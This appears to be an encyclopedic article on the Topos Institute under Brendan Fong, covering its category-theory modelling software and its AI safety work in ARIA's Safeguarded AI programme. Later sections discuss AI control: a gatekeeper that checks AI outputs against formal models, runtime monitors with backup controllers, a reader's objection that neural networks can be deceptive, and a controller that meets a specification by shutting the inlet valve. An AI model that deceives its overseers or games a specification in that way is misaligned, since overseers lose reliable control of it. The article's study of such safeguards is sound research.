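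In August 2022 the FTX Foundation, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded, awarded the Topos Institute $30,000 towards a research retreat planned for the following January. The grant was about 2 percent of the institute's revenue that year. FTX collapsed in November amid allegations of severe financial mismanagement, and within about a week Fong published the *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022). He wrote that the institute was declining the grant, had begun to return the money in full, and had never received anything else from the foundation. He hoped the returned money would help to repay people who had lost money.

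### AlgebraicJulia and StockFlow

Evan Patterson, a data scientist and software engineer, was the lead developer of AlgebraicJulia when he joined the institute. AlgebraicJulia is a family of packages, written in the programming language Julia, for building and simulating models with category theory. One of them, Catlab, stores data the way Spivak had described databases, and can also hold graphs or the tables that statisticians use. Sophie Libkind started another, AlgebraicDynamics, for combining systems that change over time. Its documentation includes a model of malaria.

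A contract from the Georgia Institute of Technology paid for some of the early work. One of the first aims was to let researchers quickly build models of COVID-19 from information about several cities. Epidemic modeling became the most developed application, through the institute's collaboration with Baez and Nate Osgood, a computer scientist at the University of Saskatchewan. Osgood, who had worked on Canada's response to the pandemic, told Quanta Magazine he was frustrated that existing software did not let experts from different fields combine what they knew.

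Epidemiologists often draw stock-and-flow diagrams. A stock is the number of people in some condition, such as susceptible or infected, and a flow is the rate at which people move from one stock to another. Each diagram translates into equations. StockFlow, the package that Osgood, Baez and their colleagues wrote, represents each diagram as a component that can be connected to others, much as Fong's thesis represents circuits.

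Suppose one team models infection, with stocks of susceptible, infected and recovered people. If S people are susceptible and I are infected, 0.0003 × S × I people catch the disease each day. Another team models vaccination, with stocks of susceptible and vaccinated people, and 1 percent of the susceptible people get a vaccine each day. To join the diagrams, the teams only have to specify that the susceptible people are the same stock in both. The flows out of that stock then add up:

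dS/dt = −0.0003 × S × I − 0.01 × S.

With 900 susceptible and 100 infected people, infection removes 27 people a day from the shared stock and vaccination removes 9, so the stock falls at a rate of 36 a day. The two diagrams are joined at this stock by the same gluing that merged the ends of two resistors. Each team can keep working on its own diagram without rewriting the other's equations.

The formal structure can also prevent simpler mistakes. As Baez explained to Quanta Magazine, if a modeller types "35" into conventional software, the program doesn't record whether that means 35 dollars, 35 people or 35 doses of a drug. A model that distinguishes these quantities makes it harder to add people to doses.

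### CatColab

All this still requires programming in Julia. Announcing CatColab, which runs in a browser, Patterson (2024) wrote that the institute wants to open such modelling to people with no training in category theory, or in mathematics generally. According to the Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024), a team should be able to start with rough notes and end with a large joint model precise enough to simulate. Fong compares CatColab to the spreadsheet, which people in almost any line of work can use, but he wants its users to be able to describe the world in their own concepts, without first turning them into numbers or formal logic.

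Fong gave Gilliam the example of an airliner to explain why this matters. Thousands of people design its parts, make guesses, revise them and hand responsibility to one another, and the aircraft may fly for decades. Gilliam added that manufacturers sometimes keep retired engineers on retainer in case someone needs to ask why they made a decision. Fong hopes better modelling tools will preserve that knowledge.

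The first version of CatColab came out in October 2024. By February 2025 it had user accounts and a fuller database for saving and sharing models, and the institute thought it ready for scientists to explore, though still experimental, according to the Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025). The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced notebooks that users can combine to build large models out of smaller ones, and by June users could join every kind of model in CatColab, including stock-and-flow diagrams, by sharing variables.

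*CatColab v0.6* (2026), the Topos Institute's announcement of the June version, gives an example with grass, rabbits and foxes. A user makes two copies of a general predator-prey diagram, one with rabbits as the predator and grass as the prey, and the other with foxes as the predator and rabbits as the prey. Treating the rabbits in both copies as the same gives a food chain, and CatColab can draw a summary of how the pieces fit together. Users of this version can also write their own differential equations, as long as they are polynomial, and reuse them in other models.

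The June version connects CatColab to AlgebraicJulia for the first time. Only one analysis uses the connection, a proof of concept that turns a diagram into a table of data. The institute plans to use the connection later for more advanced simulations, including models that follow individual agents.

### Slow uptake

Few people outside the field have adopted these methods so far. Quanta Magazine reported that, as of March 2026, StockFlow had yet to spread among epidemiologists and applied category theorists had not established themselves in climate science, the subject that first drew Baez and Fong to this work. Matteo Capucci, an applied category theorist, told the magazine that "We're underdogs and nobody likes us" is not completely true but "a bit true". Some of the resistance predates these applications, as Spivak told Laurens that some people called category theory's level of abstraction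 absurd when it was new.

Climate modellers have a practical reason to hesitate, because their models already work well enough to use, even though the parts fit together without much mathematical rigour. Applied category theorists argue that more rigour would make the models stronger and easier to extend, but someone would have to rebuild them first. Fong told Gilliam that the models contain millions of lines of code, often in the old language FORTRAN, that thousands of scientists have written over half a century. Fong would like to work on climate models, but thinks the institute must first succeed on many smaller problems.

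The practitioners' replies are mostly about the future. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who had told the magazine how reluctant people are to rebuild their models, expects the work to become very important eventually. Others in the field expect it to prove worthwhile as systems grow more complex and connected, and as AI plays a larger part in them. Capucci argues that a modular method developed once can be used in many situations, which would spread out the initial effort. Hadzihasanovic and Capucci both work on Safeguarded AI, a British research programme that also funds Topos.

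Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, defended StockFlow more specifically, saying, "This is genuinely something that could be used." Osgood teaches the software to his students in the hope that the next generation of modellers will adopt it. He helped to write it, so his own use is weak evidence that other epidemiologists will want it, but students who already know the method will not have the same difficulty switching to it.

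CatColab could make this easier for others, since a new user can start by drawing a familiar kind of diagram in a browser. The institute had hoped one of its tools would have a hundred weekly users by mid-2026. Its announcement of the new version that June included no user numbers.

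## AI safety work under Fong's direction

Four months after the Topos Institute opened, it held an online summit, *Finding the Right Abstractions*, for category theorists and AI safety researchers. Many people in AI safety wanted better abstractions for thinking about intelligence, agency and optimisation, and category theory has many tools for building abstractions. The organisers called this a "hammer and nail situation" on the event page.

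The summit grew out of exchanges with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does mathematical research on AI safety. It met for two mornings a week over three weeks in May 2021. The organisers wanted the two communities to discuss human flourishing and existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, and to find work they could do together. Spivak organised it with the AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's Long Term Future Fund paid for it. Fong was running the institute at the time, but he was not on the organising committee or listed as a speaker.

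Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist, recorded the event and wrote the final report, *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*. Hirsh judged that the summit had succeeded in bringing the groups together, but many conversations followed an awkward pattern. A safety researcher would pose a problem, such as how to control AI, and a category theorist would question the concept, perhaps by asking whether a thermostat controls the temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but admitted that this must be frustrating for people with urgent problems, and in most conversations heard no explicit attempt to move on to useful tools. Hirsh suggested another summit to test whether any of the abstractions were suited to the job.

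Before the summit, the organisers shared a recorded conversation about AI safety and category theory between Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to the institute, and David Dalrymple, a software engineer. Dalrymple later ran the British programme that gave the institute's mathematicians a chance to build such tools.

### The Singapore conference

Fong had a much more direct part in the Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good, which the institute and the government of Singapore held from 4 to 6 December 2023. Fong and Shaowei Lin, then the institute's director of research, directed it with two Singaporean officials, Ruimin He and Wanyi Weng, and helped run the discussions. Fong described the conference in *SCAI* (2024), a post on the institute's blog.

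The 42 delegates included professors, policymakers and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. They had to agree on questions about AI that were important and could realistically be answered. In three days, they cut an initial 170 questions to 12 through debate and indicative votes, and published a 74-page report.

Each question has three parts. The first gives the context and assumptions, so that people who disagree can see whether they started from different premises. The second gives the exact wording and explains which other questions a good answer would unlock. The third describes signs of progress, to show that the question is tractable and suggest what a successful answer might look like. Fong wanted the delegates to agree on what mattered before anyone proposed solutions. He compared the format to the institute's modelling software, because in both, people work on structured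 pieces while everyone can see the whole.

In the same post, Fong wrote that he was sure AI would reshape the world in the coming years, but not sure how. He hoped it would help people discover medicines and materials, understand their communities, and run shared enterprises in ways that take more of the people affected into account. He feared it might push people out of their jobs and communities, entrench bias and inequality, damage the environment, cause industrial accidents that kill large numbers of people, and even do "irreparable harm to society and humanity".

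The 12 questions are a poorer guide to what Fong thinks. The official foreword, SCAI (2023), states that they do not necessarily represent the views of any participant or organiser. In the most concrete use of the report that Fong mentions, four delegates who sat on the United Nations' advisory board on AI took it to the board's first meeting in New York later that week.

### Fong's power-grid argument

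The institute's largest piece of AI safety work is part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. He originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to limit the risks of other AI systems. The aim was to give AI the kind of numerical safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

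Three category theorists at the Berkeley office, Sophie Libkind, David Jaz Myers and Owen Lynch, wrote a successful proposal to the programme and moved to Britain to carry it out, according to Baez's *Category Theorists in AI* (2025). Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (August 2025) describes the institute's UK branch as "largely funded by ARIA". Fong is not on the project's published team, but he is responsible for it as chief executive and as a UK trustee, and he explained the case for it in his interview with FreakTakes.

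His starting premise was that AI systems will increasingly act in the world, sometimes in critical infrastructure. They could help run the British power grid, for example, or plan new power stations. A mistake could cause blackouts, economic damage and deaths, so engineers can't simply test an AI system by connecting it to the grid.

Fong wants experts from different fields to first build a shared formal model of the grid. Power engineers might describe the lines and generators, while others describe the weather and how demand varies. They must also negotiate the constraints that any solution has to respect, for example that no line ever carries more than its rated load, even after a power station fails. AI systems then search for solutions inside the model, where a bad solution does no harm. Before anyone uses a solution on the real grid, the team checks it against the constraints with theorem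 provers and other formal verification tools, and also tests the model and the constraints themselves. Fong said this could produce very strong evidence, "almost guarantees", that the system is safe enough to deploy.

Matteo Capucci, who also works on the programme, made a similar case in a comment on Baez's post. He wrote that human experts do most of the balancing of electric grids today, and that doing it better would help the shift to clean energy. He described the programme as "next-gen control theory" and said that most of its ingredients already exist, but combining them is new.

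### Double categorical systems theory

Myers leads the institute's project "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI" with Libkind, Lynch, Spivak and James Fairbanks of the University of Florida. They are developing a framework in which experts and computers can design a model of the setting where an AI system will work, and then verify that the system is safe there. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), Libkind and Myers set out the mathematics, which they now call DOTS.

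In such a model, it matters how systems connect to each other and how one description of a system may simplify another. A double category can represent both kinds of relationship. In DOTS, the objects of the double category are interfaces, which list what a system can exchange with its surroundings. One of its two kinds of arrow describes how to connect interfaces, and the other compares them. The systems themselves form a further layer. A connection pattern combines the systems that fit it into a larger system, and a map between systems can show that a simple model correctly summarises a detailed one.

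The theory leaves open what a system is, so the same rules apply to many kinds of model. Baez says his work on structured and decorated cospans helped inspire it, which makes Fong's thesis an indirect influence on the project.

### Two tanks

Patterson (2026), in *Call for applications*, explains the purpose of this work with the example of two tanks in a chemical plant, joined by a pipe. An engineer wants to prove that the level in either tank never rises above a critical threshold. It would be convenient to check each part separately, check the connections, and conclude that the whole system is safe. Patterson calls a theorem that justifies this inference a compositionality theorem.

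The simplest case to work through is one in which water runs only from an upper tank to a lower one. Suppose the tanks have these properties:

| | Upper tank | Lower tank |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the water that drains each minute | 20% | 25% |
| Assumption about inflow per minute | At most 20 litres | At most 20 litres |
| Safe level | At most 100 litres | At most 80 litres |
| Highest level after another minute | 0.8 × 100 + 20 = 100 | 0.75 × 80 + 20 = 80 |
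| Guarantee about outflow per minute | At most 0.2 × 100 = 20 | At most 0.25 × 80 = 20 |

A tank that starts at a safe level stays safe as long as its assumption about inflow holds. The upper tank guarantees an outflow of at most 20 litres a minute, which is what the lower tank assumes about its inflow. So if the plant never pumps more than 20 litres a minute into the upper tank, both levels stay safe. If the lower tank could take only 15 litres a minute, the check on the connection would fail, and the engineer would know where the problem was.

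This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning and goes back to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Capucci and Myers (2026) put it into the DOTS framework in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. They treat each tank as a Moore machine, which has an internal state that determines its output and changes when it receives an input. The proof for each machine must show that a safe state and a permitted input lead to another safe state, and that every safe state gives an output that meets the guarantee.

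Capucci and Myers observed that these two statements have almost the same form as the machine's two functions, one for changing state and one for producing output. A wiring pattern also consists of two functions, one carrying outputs outward and one carrying inputs inward, so it can have a certificate of the same kind. They prove that certified machines joined by certified wiring form a certified system. A second rule uses the other direction of the double category. If a simple model is safe and correctly summarises a detailed one, the detailed one is safe in the corresponding sense. An engineer could therefore prove the limit for a model that tracks only water levels and apply it to one that also tracks temperature.

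Real tanks and power grids change continuously, so the two also develop a version for differential equations. It uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from rest, much as energy does for a pendulum with friction. Suppose x returns to zero on its own but a disturbance *a* pushes it away, so that dx/dt = −x + a. Then x² changes at the rate −2x² + 2xa, which is never more than a² − x². This shows, without solving the equation, that x² shrinks whenever x is larger in size than the disturbance.

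Now let x disturb a second system, dy/dt = −y + x. The sum x² + y² changes at a rate of at most a² − y², which doesn't force the sum to shrink when only x is large. Counting x² twice fixes this, because 2x² + y² changes at a rate of at most 2a² − x² − y². The connection uses up some of the first system's tendency to settle, so the first system must have enough to spare. Capucci and Myers call the amount used "slack" and give a rule for adding it up as systems are joined.

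Their paper is about the algebra, and they leave its use in practical verification software to later work. Patterson's tank example also needs more theory. Water in a level pipe can run either way, so the tanks and the pipe share variables for pressure and flow, rather than one tank simply feeding the other. Patterson writes that so far the strategy works for generalised Moore machines. In November 2026 the institute was looking for a postdoctoral researcher to extend it to shared variables.

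### What the model leaves out

A proof about a model covers only what is in the model. If dirt half blocks the upper tank's drain, only 10 percent of the water leaves each minute. The tank, at 100 litres with an inflow of 20, then rises to 0.9 × 100 + 20 = 110 litres. The proof is still correct, but the tank exceeds its limit. A model of a power grid could omit far more, including people who are trying to break the grid.

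In a related objection under Baez's post, a reader called Alex argued that filtering an AI system's output through models of the world gives too little control, because neural networks can be deceptive, and that safety needs a theory of what happens inside them. Baez replied that Dalrymple was designing the box, not the genie, and quoted him as promising guarantees "relative to specific contexts of use". This reply answers the demand for a theory of neural networks, since the box is supposed to work whatever is inside it. But it also concedes the point about models, because the guarantee is only as good as the description of the context.

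Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director by May 2026, gives the programme's fullest reply in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*. She proposes to keep checking the model after deployment by comparing its predictions with sensor readings. If the upper tank holds 50 litres and the inflow is 10 litres a minute, the model predicts that the tank will still hold 50 litres a minute later. With the half-blocked drain it would hold 55, and the monitor could raise an alarm long before the tank reached 100. For systems that control themselves, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about how the three behave together.

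The engineer can also include the uncertainty in the model. If the drain might remove anywhere from 10 to 20 percent a minute, the engineer can prove the limit for the worst case, but must then halve the permitted inflow to 10 litres. The programme's theorists want to handle such uncertainty, including cases where nobody knows the probabilities. These measures make Fong's argument considerably stronger, though a monitor can catch only what its sensors detect, and the proof about the backup controller also depends on a model.

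Baez's own doubts are about how people will use the work. He has stayed out of the programme and watches it with "profoundly mixed emotions", partly because mathematics he developed for epidemiology is now going into AI. Capucci answered that category theorists work at too abstract a level to rule out harmful applications. He thinks they should encourage good applications and be politically active, and he expects the programme to do more good than harm.

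### The change of plan

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the 22 theory projects that ARIA originally funded to jointly define languages for models, specifications and proofs. The programme was also going to give £18 million to a non-profit for machine-learning research, but Dalrymple cancelled that part in the autumn of 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, he said that AI had improved faster than he expected and that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities he had meant to pay for. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

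The theory work narrowed at about the same time. Myers was supposed to integrate all the teams' formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. On 20 November, Baez reported in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that Dalrymple had cut all but a few teams off from the main project and that they "can now do whatever they want". The remaining parts were software for programming with category theory, DOTS, and some example applications. Baez, who was not involved, apologised in advance for any errors.

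ARIA gave a milder account when it announced Ammann's appointment in 2026, saying that contracts, funding and objectives for the tools had not changed. Both accounts can be true if the other teams kept their grants but no longer had to fit their work into a common framework. In August 2026 ARIA listed seven of the 22 projects as closed and the Topos project as active.

The change made Myers's theory one of the programme's main components. According to Baez, it also required Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others to finish a 300-page account of the whole system by September 2026. On 23 November, Patterson described a book on DOTS by Myers, Brown, Capucci and others, probably the same work, as still in preparation. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so the Topos branch that depends largely on ARIA will soon need other funding.

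The applications moved away from Fong's example. ARIA dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy and transport later. The programme has also given up much of its original political aim, because Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

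Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he had called himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", but now looks to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, as a path to aligned AI.

### Cheap proofs and hard specifications

Formal verification used to be slow mainly because people had to find the proofs. In 2026 AI systems write formal proofs. A small program can check every step, so nobody needs to trust the system that wrote the proof. In the tank example, an AI system could search for the limits of 100, 80 and 20 litres, and the checker would only have to do the arithmetic in the table.

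Choosing what to prove is still difficult. If the specification for a plant says only that the tanks must never overflow, a controller can satisfy it by permanently closing the inlet valve, which also stops production. Even a perfect proof that the controller meets the specification would not reveal the mistake. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely.

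In Fong's power-grid argument, this shifts the work towards the first two steps, in which experts build the model and agree on the constraints. The institute's software is meant to help with both steps. Separate guarantees for each part could make the task easier, since an engineer can judge a claim about one tank more readily than one about a whole plant. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people a power cut would affect may disagree.

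Ammann wants AI to help here too, by drawing out knowledge that experts have never written down and finding edge cases and hidden assumptions in a draft. Ammann writes that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are.
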